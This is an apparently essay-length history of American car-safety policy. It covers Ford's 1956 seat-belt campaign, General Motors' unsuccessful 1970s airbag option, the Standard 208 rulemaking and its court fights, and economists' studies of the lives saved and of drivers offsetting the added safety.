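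Popular accounts put take-up of the belts anywhere from 2 to 20 percent. Ronan's 11.2 percent comes from a Harvard dissertation, and "one of every seven" comes from a Ford press release of November 1956. According to the University of Illinois Archives page, 14 percent of buyers took the whole "Lifeguard" package, which cannot be right, since most of the package was standard on every car. That number may come from Ford's belt figure, or from a Ford questionnaire in which 14 percent of buyers named safety as their main reason for choosing the car.

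These figures may understate the demand for belts, because Ford ran short of them. McNamara, who ran the Ford division and had championed the campaign, told Congress in 1956 that the company suddenly wanted 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month for aircraft. Dealers could not keep belts in stock. Other makers, which promoted safety less, sold fewer belts. Studebaker reported 4.7 percent, and Ronan estimates that no more than 5 to 7 percent of all buyers of 1956 cars took them. The gap suggests that Ford's advertising worked, although it may also have attracted customers who already cared more about safety.

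### Did the campaign cost Ford sales?

Ford's management began to play down safety in late January 1956, and by late summer Ford's advertisements did not mention it. The official reason was falling sales. According to Ronan, Ford's factory sales of cars fell 25.5 percent in 1956, while the industry's fell 26.6 percent. But his own count of cars implies an industry decline of only about 15 percent. If that lower figure is right, the industry did much better than Ford, and the campaign would look like a failure.

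Market shares are a safer guide because they come from registrations, which count the cars people bought. Ford's share rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while General Motors' stayed at 50.8 percent. There is no sign in these figures that talk of crashes drove customers away, but they are not evidence that safety attracted them either, because Ford's share often moved by more than 0.8 points without a safety campaign. It had fallen by about three points in 1955, and it rose by two more in 1957, when the company was again advertising style and performance.

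Other changes complicate the comparison. Chevrolet had restyled its cars for 1956 and was winning stock car races, while Ford's cars looked much as they had the year before. Some Ford officials believed that the safety theme had sold an extra 200,000 cars. That would be about one Ford in eight, but Ronan gives no forecast to check it against. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, an account by car enthusiasts, finds little evidence of a sales disaster and concludes that most buyers ignored the safety message. It also reports that the Lifeguard name and features lasted until at least the 1959 models, with much less publicity, contrary to the common story that Ford scrapped the package after a year.

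Executives who said that safety didn't sell may have meant that it didn't win customers from rivals. Plenty of people who were already buying a Ford would pay $16 for padding, but far fewer would choose a Ford over a more stylish Chevrolet because it was safer, and a car company's survival depends on that choice. On this reading, Ford's experiment was modestly successful at selling options, but there is no proof that it won customers from Chevrolet, its main rival.

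General Motors may have helped to end the campaign. Ronan, relying on Nader, reports that in December 1955 a General Motors executive, with the approval of the company's president, called Ford's vice-president of sales to object, and that others appealed to Ford managers who had once worked for General Motors. They made the company's usual complaint that talk of collisions put customers off. The allegation is plausible, given General Motors' public statements about safety, but Ronan does not give General Motors' side, and Ford's worsening position against Chevrolet that winter was reason enough for Ford to change tactics.

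The campaign also shows competition working, up to a point. General Motors had said that it would not offer belts, but it was offering them by late autumn 1955, within a few months of Ford's launch, although no law was in prospect. The belts sold for its Chevrolets and Pontiacs were among those that failed Consumers Union's test. Customers could see whether a rival offered belts but could not check whether they would hold, so competition spread the feature without ensuring that it worked. The market was also not entirely free of government influence, since one of McNamara's arguments to colleagues was that Washington would step in if the industry did nothing.

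Ronan's conclusion that safety was "very marketable" deserves some caution. NHTSA commissioned the study and published it in 1979, when the government had ordered car makers to begin fitting passive restraints and opponents were predicting that the public would reject them. That same year, a federal appeals court held that the agency had to take public reaction into account. Evidence that buyers had once welcomed safety was therefore useful to NHTSA. Ronan's sales figures come from trade publications, congressional testimony and Ford, and they support a milder claim than he makes.

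### The estimate of 200,000 deaths

Ronan also argues that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. Ford had estimated that putting belts in all motor vehicles would cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 20,000, and the 200,000 is that yearly reduction multiplied by ten. The calculation assumes that people would wear the belts fitted in their cars, which Nash's check of its customers' cars had contradicted.

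A rough correction shrinks the number a great deal. A lap belt lowers its wearer's risk of dying by 30 to 40 percent, according to NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984). Suppose that 20 percent of people had worn belts, which is generous for the period, and take the middle of the range for how well belts work:

40,000 deaths × 0.35 × 0.20 = 2,800 lives a year, or 28,000 in ten years.

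That estimate is still based on every car having belts from the first day. If belts had come only with new cars, and the fleet had taken about ten years to turn over, roughly half of the cars would have had them on average, and the total would fall to about 14,000. Even this is too high, because the 40,000 deaths include pedestrians. It also depends on Ronan's assumption that the rest of the industry would have followed if Ford had persisted. Thousands of deaths would be a grave consequence of a change in advertising strategy, but the figure of 200,000 has no sound basis.

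### General Motors and the airbag

Unlike a seat belt, an airbag does not have to be worn. In June 1970, when the government was proposing to require passive restraints from the start of 1973, General Motors promised to make airbags standard on one million of its 1974 cars, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Background Manual on the Occupant Restraint Issue* (1978). The institute is a research body that insurers fund, and it favoured a mandate. Nader, in *The Air Bag Dust*, recalls that General Motors' president, Edward Cole, promised airbags on all the company's cars by the autumn of 1974.

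General Motors built 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags in early 1973 as a trial run. That August, Cole cut the plan for 1974 from more than a million cars to no more than 150,000, blaming both the government's handling of the standard and the company's tooling problems. The company eventually offered airbags as an option on large Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles, for $225 in 1974 and $315 by 1976. It had the capacity to build 300,000 airbag cars over the three model years but sold 10,243, fewer than one in 200 of the 2.2 million cars on which buyers could have ordered the option.

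General Motors explained that it had tried to sell the airbag. *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) reproduces the company's written answer to a congressional committee. According to that answer, General Motors had given every Cadillac, Buick and Oldsmobile dealer a ten-minute film, run a full-page advertisement in newspapers in the twenty largest markets and in national news publications, and priced the airbag well below what it cost to make. The company had no data on how many airbag cars dealers kept in stock.

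However, a 1976 *Wall Street Journal* survey of dealers and buyers found that many dealers knew little about airbags, rarely mentioned them and often talked interested customers out of them. Some buyers who wanted an airbag could not find a car that had one. The effort to sell airbags was also small compared with Ford's 1956 safety campaign, which took up a third of the company's advertising.

In 1982 NHTSA paid for a study of what had gone wrong, to learn whether airbags could succeed as an option. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing* (1983) drew on programme documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. It found that dealers who were enthusiastic at first tended to sell more airbags, though some of them later regretted stocking the cars. No dealer who started out sceptical was won over.

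The study also found that General Motors had promoted the airbag as a comfort feature that freed people from the shoulder belt, while customers worried that it might go off by accident, block their view or be very expensive to replace. Buyers who chose an airbag had to give up the tilting steering wheel, a popular option on expensive cars. The consultants thought the company had picked the wrong cars too, because demand for airbags was higher among owners of smaller cars, who felt more exposed. But in General Motors' own surveys, owners of its small cars were willing to pay less for an airbag than owners of its large ones. The company also had no airbag system for small cars.

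The retrospective is useful for learning what dealers and customers disliked, but less so for judging how much each complaint mattered. The researchers asked people to explain a failure at least six years after it happened, for a client that hoped to show that better marketing could fix it. Customers' interest may have affected dealers' enthusiasm, as well as the other way around. No group of dealers had received better training or a car with both an airbag and a tilting wheel, so nobody can say how many more cars either change would have sold.

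Surveys of airbag owners gave mixed evidence of demand. In a 1976 survey, the most common reason for having an airbag was that the car they wanted already had one, so even the 10,243 sales overstate the number of people who sought one out. Yet only 4 percent of these owners said they would refuse a free airbag in their next car, compared with 30 percent of people without one. Among 475 comments from owners in a 1977 survey, only five complained that a dealer had discouraged them, but the survey did not include customers whom dealers had successfully discouraged.

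### Whether the price explains the failure

Price may explain more of the failure than the consultants acknowledged. NHTSA gathered surveys from 1971 to 1983 that asked people what they would pay for an airbag, and converted the amounts to 1982 dollars. Most answers fell between about $150 and $350. Roughly half of drivers would buy at a price near the top of that range, and few would pay more than $400. General Motors had charged $453 to $549 in the same dollars.

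The surveys probably exaggerate demand. When pollsters hired by Consumer Alert, a group that opposed an airbag mandate, described the device in 1978, 47 percent of people favoured it. Support fell to 14 percent after people heard its price, the cost of replacing it and how well it worked compared with belts. The size of the drop partly reflects which facts the interviewers chose to present. But even 14 percent is about thirty times the share of General Motors customers who bought an airbag. People overstate to interviewers what they would buy, and that tendency, the missing steering wheel and reluctant dealers could all have contributed to the difference.

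Around 1980, Nader asked Elliott "Pete" Estes, Cole's successor as president, whether the company was abandoning airbags. Estes kept returning to "economics" and put the retail price at about $600 if the company sold 200,000 cars. Nader called this inflated, pointing to a government estimate of $112 and the company's own 1977 figure of $193. In 1984 NHTSA settled on $320 for high-volume production. Allowing for inflation, the company's $193 comes to roughly $310, close to NHTSA's figure. The government's $112 was much too low, so the official case for airbags had understated their cost, though Estes's $600 was high.

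Allstate announced a 30 percent discount on medical and injury coverage for airbag cars in October 1973, and several other insurers followed. But the discounts were far smaller than the cost of an airbag. NHTSA later estimated that an airbag would save its owner $76 to $158 in premiums over the life of the car and cost $364 in purchase price and extra fuel. Insurers pass on only the savings from claims they expect to avoid. Most of an airbag's value is in protecting the owner's own life and health, which premiums don't reflect, so buyers had to care enough about a remote risk to pay the rest themselves.

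### What the government was doing meanwhile

The timing of General Motors' airbag offer followed the government's rules more closely than any sign of demand. The 1970 promise came when a mandate seemed about two and a half years away. In 1971 the government let car makers comply for two years with belts and a warning system, and in 1972 it added a third choice, an ignition interlock that stopped the car from starting until people in front had buckled up. That December a court sent the standard back for revision. The following summer, General Motors cut its plan from a million airbag cars to 150,000. In April 1975, with the option still on sale, the company told the government that it would drop airbags after the 1976 models, which left its dealers little reason to learn how to sell them.

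In an abstract reprinted by Legal History Blog (2015), historian Jameson Wetmore lists airbags among the ideas that Americans tried or debated in the 1970s, along with modified belts, belt-use laws and interlocks. Interlocks annoyed so many motorists that Congress overturned the interlock requirement in 1974, the year airbags went on sale to private buyers.

At hearings in 1977 the transportation secretary, Brock Adams, repeatedly asked why manufacturers had virtually stopped developing passive restraints once the pressure of a coming rule eased. The manufacturers gave no clear answer. General Motors' complaint about the government was fair in one respect, because a company that spent heavily on airbags for a deadline that kept moving would bear costs its rivals could avoid. But a company that expected customers to reward it for airbags would have had less reason to care about the deadline.

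Slow sales also kept people from learning how well airbags worked. By early 1977 about 11,000 General Motors cars had them, including the fleet Chevrolets. *Air Bag Update* (Smith, 1977) reported that these cars' 400 million miles of driving were still too few for statistically valid conclusions. By March 1978 investigators knew of 185 crashes in which an airbag had inflated, including a few in cars from other makers. Four of the 267 people in the front seats died. If General Motors had built the million airbag cars it promised in 1970, there would have been roughly ninety times as many crashes to learn from, and customers in the late 1970s could have judged the airbag on its record.

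## Before-and-after studies: seat belt and airbag mandates

General Motors scaled back its airbag plans as federal deadlines slipped. Those deadlines existed because Congress had decided in 1966 to stop leaving car safety to manufacturers. In November 1965 Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, had published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car makers of selling cars they knew how to make safer. A few months later senators learned that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate him, and the company's president apologised at a public hearing.

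The manufacturers offered to set safety standards themselves, but their trade association's opposition to a common seat belt standard in 1954 did not help their case. Both houses of Congress passed bills for federal standards without a vote against, and the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law in September 1966. Justice White (1983) wrote in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* that the Act required each standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and state its requirements objectively. Manufacturers later used all three conditions to challenge the government's rules.

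### Belts, interlocks and airbags, 1967 to 1974

In 1967 the government issued Standard 208, which required seat belts in all new cars. The rule changed less than it might seem, because many states already had such a requirement and American car makers had made front lap belts standard by their 1964 models. Few people wore the belts, and in 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring passive restraints instead. By 1972 it had decided to require full passive protection for front-seat occupants of cars built after August 1975. Until then, installing an ignition interlock was one way to comply.

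The car makers replied that airbags were not ready and that belts already protected anyone who wore them. Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca took their complaints to President Nixon in April 1971. Chrysler and other companies sued, arguing among other things that the government could not demand technology still under development. The court disagreed and found substantial evidence for passive restraints, but it sent the standard back because the government had not specified the test dummy precisely enough.

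Most manufacturers chose the interlock for their 1974 models. When public anger led Congress to overturn it, Congress also barred the government from requiring buzzers that sounded until people buckled up, and gave itself a veto over any future standard that manufacturers could meet with something other than seat belts. The manufacturers could fairly say that the public resented being forced to protect itself. Supporters of passive restraints could answer that they wanted devices like airbags, which work without any action by the driver, while the interlock kept the car from starting until the driver acted.

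### The abandoned sales trial and the repeal

In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, reopened the question of whether to require passive restraints. For a public hearing that summer, the U.S. Department of Transportation (1976) asked for comments on the proper role of the federal government, the costs and benefits of different restraints, and whether the public would accept them. Coleman concluded that passive restraints were feasible and affordable but expected widespread resistance, so he suspended the requirement and negotiated a demonstration programme.

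The programme would have been a much better sales trial than General Motors' airbag option. According to NHTSA, Ford agreed to build 140,000 airbag cars, General Motors 300,000 and Mercedes 900, while Volkswagen promised at least 125,000 cars with automatic belts. The companies expected to charge about $100 for airbags covering the whole front seat, less than a third of General Motors' last price. But the agreements released the companies if the government made passive restraints compulsory. Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, did so in 1977, and the manufacturers dropped the programme. Adams's rule was to cover large cars from the 1982 model year and all cars by 1984, but the government repealed it before it took effect.

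In February 1981 the new Reagan administration reopened the rule, citing the car industry's financial trouble. NHTSA had assumed in 1977 that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags and 40 percent would have automatic belts, which fasten to the door and wrap around the occupant as the door closes. By 1981 manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, nearly all of a type that owners could detach and leave detached. NHTSA repealed the requirement, reasoning that it could no longer predict even a five-point rise in belt use, that the rule would cost about $1 billion, and that people would resent safety regulation if they paid for belts that did nothing.

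State Farm and other insurers, who paid for the injuries, sued. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. All nine justices agreed that, if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags, which it had not mentioned in its decision. Five of them also thought the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Justice White pointed out that an occasional belt user must remember to fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until its owner disconnects it. Surveys showed that belt use was more than twice as high in cars with automatic belts as in cars with manual ones.

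The four dissenters on that point reasonably objected that the surveys could not show what people would do with belts they had not asked for, because buyers had chosen the surveyed cars, which also had interlocks. The Court required the agency to give reasons for abandoning passive restraints, but did not decide that they were worth their cost.

### The 1984 compromise and the 1991 law

NHTSA went back to the evidence and estimated how many deaths each option would prevent in a typical year once every car had the equipment:

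| Option | Deaths prevented per year | Added cost per car |
|---|---|---|
| Airbags across the front seat, no belts worn | 3,780 to 8,630 | $364 |
| Automatic belts, 20% of people using them | 520 to 980 | $51 |
| Automatic belts, 70% using them | 5,030 to 7,510 | $51 |
| Belt-use laws in every state, 40% using belts | 2,830 to 3,590 | None |
| Belt-use laws in every state, 70% using belts | 5,920 to 7,510 | None |

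These estimates supported the manufacturers' argument that the cheapest way to save lives was to make people wear the belts they already owned. The argument's weakness was that no state had a law in force requiring this. Nobody could settle in advance whether automatic belts would save 500 lives or 7,500, because the number depended on what drivers would do.

In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule requiring passive restraints in 10 percent of cars in the 1987 model year, 25 percent the next year, 40 percent in the third and all cars from September 1989. The U.S. Department of Transportation would cancel the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt-use laws by April 1989. To avoid the large cost of passive restraints, car makers financed a campaign for state belt laws. New York's took effect first, at the end of 1984, and most states followed.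 But too few of the laws met the department's criteria, so the full requirement stayed in place.

Dole had considered requiring airbags in every car. *Geier v. American Honda*, a later U.S. Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, lists the reasons for deciding against it: people might disable the airbags or fail to pay for new ones after a crash, automatic belts were likely to be more cost-effective, and airbags in small cars might injure people who were not wearing belts, especially children. Dole's department let manufacturers choose, partly because it thought having both devices on the road was the only way to get definitive data on them.

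That freedom of choice also protected manufacturers from liability for leaving out airbags. In 1992 Alexis Geier suffered serious injuries when her 1987 Honda hit a tree, and she sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. The government argued that a verdict in her favour would undermine a rule designed to encourage a variety of restraints, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for Honda by five votes to four.

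In 1991, 22 years after the 1969 proposal, Congress required airbags for both front seats in all cars from the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later. Manufacturers could no longer choose automatic belts instead. They put up little resistance this time, since many were already replacing automatic belts with airbags.

### What economists expected

Economists were assessing whether the rule was worthwhile before it existed. *Cost-Benefit Analyses of Passive Restraints*, a chapter of a 1982 paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reviews their work, much of which concerned why people did not wear seat belts. Using a value of $200,000 for a life, Thaler and Rosen had calculated that a lap belt was worth only about $10 a year to its wearer, and that the time spent buckling up could easily be worth more, which would make it sensible not to wear one.

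Arnould and Grabowski recalculated the benefit of wearing a seat belt in 1981 and got $38 to $78 a year in 1975 dollars, well above the cost of the time spent buckling up. They concluded that people neglect small probabilities. The reviewers thought Arnould and Grabowski had dismissed discomfort too easily. Over 300 hours of driving, the benefit is between 13 and 26 cents an hour, and a driver who found a belt slightly annoying might pay that much to avoid wearing it. Later experience favours Arnould and Grabowski. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* puts belt use at 91.2 percent, and modest fines are unlikely to explain such a high rate if most people found belts a burden.

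Arnould and Grabowski estimated that automatic belts would bring society net benefits of $3.4 billion to $8.5 billion a year once nearly every car had them. Their estimates for airbags ranged from a loss of $4.9 billion to a gain of $6.6 billion. They put the cost of saving a life at $135,000 to $557,000 with automatic belts and $472,000 to $2.2 million with airbags, all in 1981 dollars. They judged that airbags would probably cost more than they were worth.

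William Nordhaus, working for five insurance companies, found that automatic belts and airbags were both worth their cost and that airbags did better. Graham, Henrion and Morgan ranked a belt-use law above either device on benefits per dollar, and a belt-use law combined with airbags first on lives saved. Every study in the review found that automatic belts were worth their cost. The manufacturers disputed the assumption about use, arguing that people who already wore belts would pay for something they did not need and that everyone else would unhook the new belts. Arnould and Grabowski's preference for automatic belts depended on people leaving them attached. Automatic belts had disappeared from new cars by the end of the 1990s.

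### How NHTSA counts the lives saved

These were forecasts. To find out what happened afterwards, NHTSA starts with the people who died and works backwards. NHTSA (2015) describes the method: the agency takes the deaths recorded in each year and uses its published estimates of how well each technology works to calculate how many people would have died without it. If a device cuts the risk of death by a fraction *e*, and *D* people who had it died, then

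lives saved = D × e ÷ (1 − e).

Suppose 100 people die wearing belts, and belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent. Without belts, about 182 people would have died in the same crashes, so belts saved about 82. The real model does this calculation for one technology at a time, in sequence, so that it doesn't count the same saved life under two devices.

The 2015 edition estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. It left out the effects of campaigns to change driver behaviour and of improvements to roads (The Regulatory Review, *Safety Standards Make an Impact*, 2015). The latest edition, from 2024, extends the count to 2019, when technology saved about 40,000 lives. NHTSA's press release took its figure of 860,000 lives from this edition and credited all of them to its standards. In the report itself, Simons and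 colleagues attribute 552,174 of the lives, or 64 percent, to the standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily.

That division depends on an assumption about what manufacturers would have done without the law. For each standard, the analysts take the share of cars that had the equipment in the last model year on sale before the government formally proposed the rule, and count that same share as voluntary in every later year. If 30 percent of cars had a feature before the proposal and all cars have it two years later, they credit the law with the other 70 percent.

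Manufacturers fitted electronic stability control to 16.8 percent of new light trucks in 2004 and 49.4 percent in 2007, the model year on sale when NHTSA proposed to require it. The method assumes that adoption would have stayed at 49.4 percent without the mandate. The method can also give manufacturers too much credit. Some of the "voluntary" equipment on 1967 cars appeared while Congress was debating the 1966 Act and the federal government was demanding safety features on the cars it bought. The analysts also admit that some early voluntary equipment might have failed the eventual standard.

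The estimate that Mashaw and Harfst criticised ended in 2002 and put the voluntary share under 14 percent. The latest edition's yearly figures for 1968 to 2002 add up to about 330,600 lives saved, almost the same total, but the voluntary share is now 43 percent. By NHTSA's new estimates, equipment that the law did not require saved more lives each year until 1986 than equipment that it required.

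The evidence that the safety equipment was worth buying is much stronger than the evidence for any particular division of the credit. Simons and colleagues estimate that all of the equipment cost about $1 trillion over 52 years and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits, or $3.7 trillion counting only avoided economic losses such as medical bills and lost work. A passenger car sold in 2019 carried about $2,400 worth of safety equipment beyond what every 1965 car had. Even if the estimate of lives saved were twice too high, the economic benefits alone would still exceed the costs.

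The same reasoning can credit something other than law, such as crash-test ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began rating cars in 1995, and no manufacturer had to earn a good rating. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates that better performance in the institute's tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. The three researchers, who work for the institute, compare the actual share of well-rated cars with the share when each test began, so they too assume that progress would have stopped. They tried to remove the effect of federal rules by limiting the comparison to cars that already had airbags and, for later models, stability control, but this changed the estimate by only a few thousand lives. Some of these lives may also be in NHTSA's total, so the two totals cannot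 simply be added.

### Belts worked when laws made people wear them

Standard 208 required belts in every new car from 1968, but fewer than 15 percent of people wore them in 1983. Low belt use held down the estimate of lives saved by all safety technology, which was 4,275 that year. By 1988, when most of the larger states had belt-use laws, the estimate had risen to 11,331, although most cars on the road already had belts in 1983.

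Critics of the mandate are largely right that it achieved very little for fifteen years. But market demand didn't succeed either, because buyers who would not fasten the belts they already had were not going to pay for better ones. The laws that finally got people to wear belts could work only because belts were already in the cars. Schumacher and colleagues, citing the agency's 2024 study, say that belts accounted for about half of the lives saved in 2019. If belt use had stayed at 15 percent instead of reaching about 90, a proportional estimate suggests that belts would have saved some 3,000 people that year instead of 20,000. This estimate is crude, because people in severe crashes are less likely than average to be wearing a belt, and belt use might have risen somewhat without laws.

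NHTSA's model credits these lives either to the manufacturer that fitted the belt or to the standard that required it. It has no category for state laws that require people to wear belts. The belt figures give some support to the long-standing complaint of Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher whose writings are collected in *Airbags*, that American policy favours technology over driver behaviour.

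### Do drivers use up the extra safety?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the federal standards had not reduced road deaths overall. Peltzman fitted a model to road deaths from 1947 to 1965, used it to predict the death rate without the 1966 Act, and found that the actual rate was about the same. Fewer car occupants died than predicted, but more pedestrians did. Peltzman's explanation was that drivers weigh time saved against danger, so they drive faster and less carefully in a safer car, and other people bear part of the risk.

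Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set this out for airbags in two equations. In simplified form:

accident risk = (a × airbag) + (b × speed), and speed = c × airbag.

Here *a* is negative because an airbag makes a bad injury less likely at a given speed, while *b* and *c* are positive if speed is dangerous and airbags encourage it. The net effect of an airbag is *a* + *bc*. Engineers measure *a*, and Peltzman claims that *bc* cancels it. Theory cannot settle whether it does, because a driver with an airbag could drive no faster, drive fast enough to cancel the whole safety gain, or do something in between.

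Complete cancellation is hard to believe for the better devices. If a belt cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 45 percent, its wearer would have to get into 82 percent more potentially fatal crashes to lose the whole benefit. Partial cancellation would take a much smaller increase in crashes and be much harder to detect. Peltzman's test also came early. By the latest NHTSA estimates, safety technology saved 2,225 people in 1972, when more than 54,000 died on the roads. A forecast built on pre-1966 trends could easily miss an effect equal to about 4 percent of deaths.

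Winston and colleagues noted that most earlier tests had found that drivers offset some of the benefit of safety devices, but that nearly all had used totals for whole countries, states or cities. Totals cannot show whether careful people are the ones who buy safer cars. They therefore surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. In that time, 271 of the drivers changed from a car without an airbag to one with it, and 270 did the same with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes. After allowing for this, they found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips.

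The first finding is useful because it means that simple comparisons between cars with and without airbags make airbags look more effective than they are. The inference about speed is much weaker, since nobody measured how fast the drivers went. The study was also far too small to show whether airbags reduce injuries. Only 16 accidents in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. Airbags were in 12 to 32 percent of the cars over the period, so three or four of those accidents would have involved one by chance, and an airbag that cut injuries by 20 percent would have prevented less than one of them.

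The sample's more than 600 lesser collisions are more informative, but the result there points against offsetting. Airbags do not prevent collisions, so if they had made people drive much more dangerously, collisions should have risen. Winston and colleagues found no significant rise. The case for offsetting is better for antilock brakes, which should prevent collisions and which drivers can feel working, though Winston and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may simply have used them badly.

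Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety wrote in 1998 that studies had repeatedly refuted the idea that drivers respond to safety devices by taking more risks. That goes too far, because many economists had found signs of this effect. The evidence fits a modest offset that varies by device, and it gives no good reason to think that belts and airbags saved no lives.

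### The people airbags killed

Airbags also harmed people directly, which estimates based on driving habits would miss. Early airbags inflated with enough force to kill a small person sitting too close, sometimes in low-speed crashes that left no one else seriously hurt. When Winston and colleagues were writing, more than 100 deaths of children and small adults had been attributed to airbags. By 2008 the count had reached about 290, with most of the deaths in cars built before 1998.

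Regulators had foreseen the danger to unbelted children during the 1984 rulemaking. Manufacturers blamed NHTSA's compliance test, saying they needed large, fast airbags to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash. NHTSA answered that its standard left them free to choose the size and timing of their airbags. Both sides were partly right. Manufacturers could have designed gentler airbags at greater cost, as several later did, but the government's choice to base its test on an unbelted man also contributed to the harm to children.

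In 1997 NHTSA temporarily relaxed the test so that manufacturers could reduce the force. A 2000 rule then required advanced airbags and, as NHTSA explained, added dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old. Meanwhile parents learned to put children in the back seat. The deaths count seriously against the mandate, though the agency estimates that airbags have saved many thousands of lives. Without a mandate, manufacturers might have found the problem while fewer cars had these airbags. But manufacturers competing to offer airbags might also have sold the same design, since many driver and passenger airbags of this kind reached showrooms before the 1991 law took effect.

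### Deaths per mile were already falling

The oldest objection to the 1966 Act is that the roads were already getting safer without it. According to federal figures, the death rate fell from about 24 per 100 million miles in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966, or about 3.2 percent a year. It then fell to 1.11 by 2019, or about 3.0 percent a year. The two rates of decline are so similar that the start of the law is hard to see on a chart of the whole period.

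Supporters of the Act reply that the decline had stopped, with the rate rising from 4.9 in 1961 to 5.5 in 1966, and that federal standards helped to restart it. Sceptics answer that the large postwar generation had just started to drive, and teenagers crash more than anyone else, so the rate would have fallen again as they grew older. One national series is not enough to choose between these accounts. The causes of a steady decline can also change over time. Early gains came from better roads, brakes and lights, and from fewer people walking, and there is no reason why such gains should have continued at 3 percent a year for another half-century.

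Before-and-after comparisons over short periods are less reliable, because other changes can hide or mimic the effect of a safety rule. Road deaths fell by about a sixth in 1974, when the ignition interlock was new, but fuel shortages and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour were also new that year. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* reports that the death rate rose from 1.11 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, with 6,900 more deaths on fewer miles, although no government had repealed a safety standard and cars were as strong as ever. The rate did not return to 1.10 until 2025, according to a federal estimate reported in Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Driving behaviour can change the national rate by a quarter in two years, which is more than any single vehicle rule could do in that time.

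### Where a comparison group exists

A before-and-after study can show that something changed and when, but identifying the cause requires a comparison with places the law did not cover. State belt-use laws allow this comparison because states adopted them at different times and police enforced them more strictly in some states than in others. A national event such as a recession affects states with and without a new law alike, so the difference between them is better evidence of the law's effect than the trend in either.

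In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used these differences to test both the agency's figures and Peltzman's theory. They found that belt use reduced road deaths, though by significantly less than NHTSA assumed, and that strict enforcement made the laws work better. They found no significant evidence that people in belts drove more dangerously. This design has gaps, since states that pass a belt law may also be cracking down on drunk driving, but it gives more convincing evidence about belt-use laws than any of the national totals.

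Nobody can run the same test on the belts and airbags themselves, because federal standards covered new cars in every state on the same dates. That left no group of American buyers to show what manufacturers would have sold without a rule. The closest substitute would have been the buyers of Coleman's 440,900 airbag cars, which Ford, General Motors and Mercedes agreed to build but never built.

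## Purchase studies: what buyers did once safety could be seen

General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags over three model years in the mid-1970s. In August 1989, car makers expected to sell 2.9 million in the 1990 model year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Bag Numbers Balloon As Rules Tighten*. This growth looks like a response to demand. Mannering and Winston (1995) argued in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* that manufacturers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers would pay more as news of real crashes spread through the media and among friends. In their view the market had worked, which cast doubt on the value of regulating car safety.

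### What new-car buyers would pay for an airbag

Mannering and Winston estimated buyers' willingness to pay for a driver's airbag and asked whether manufacturers had responded to it. Abeles and colleagues reproduce the averages:

| Model year | Average willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| 1991 | $331 |
| 1992 | $393 |
| 1993 | $505 |
| 1994 | $512 |

The average rose by 55 percent in three years, far faster than inflation. In polls, the share of consumers who said they would pay an extra $500 for an airbag also rose, from 29 percent in 1990 to 44 percent in 1992, according to Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*.

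By 1990, car buyers had more evidence about airbags than General Motors' customers did in the 1970s. In March of that year, two Chrysler LeBarons hit each other corner to corner on a hilltop in Virginia at a closing speed of 70 miles per hour. Both drivers walked away with minor injuries, although one was not wearing a seat belt. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* describes this as the first recorded collision in which an airbag protected each driver. The drivers later appeared together in a public-safety film.

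It is less clear whether buyers would have paid the full cost of an airbag. In 1989 Robert Stempel, General Motors' president, put the price at more than $500. At that price, the average buyer was not willing to pay for an airbag until about 1993, and neither were most people in the 1992 poll. But General Motors was slower than its American rivals to fit airbags and had reason to stress the cost. At NHTSA's 1984 estimate of $320 for the whole front seat, the average buyer would have been willing to pay for a driver's airbag by 1991, even after inflation.

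The 1991 figure also shows less growth in demand than it seems to. If it is in 1991 dollars, it equals about $235 in 1982 dollars, well within the range most people named in NHTSA's earlier surveys. Those surveys probably exaggerated demand, so actual demand had probably grown, but much of it may have existed before there were cars to meet it.

### The rule behind the first airbags

A federal rule, the 1984 version of Standard 208, helped to put those cars on the road. It let manufacturers choose automatic belts but favoured airbags. Each airbag car counted as one and a half cars towards the share that had to have passive restraints. A manufacturer that gave the driver an airbag could keep an ordinary belt on the passenger side until 1994, while one that chose automatic belts had to fit them on both sides by 1990, Stars and Stripes (1988) reported.

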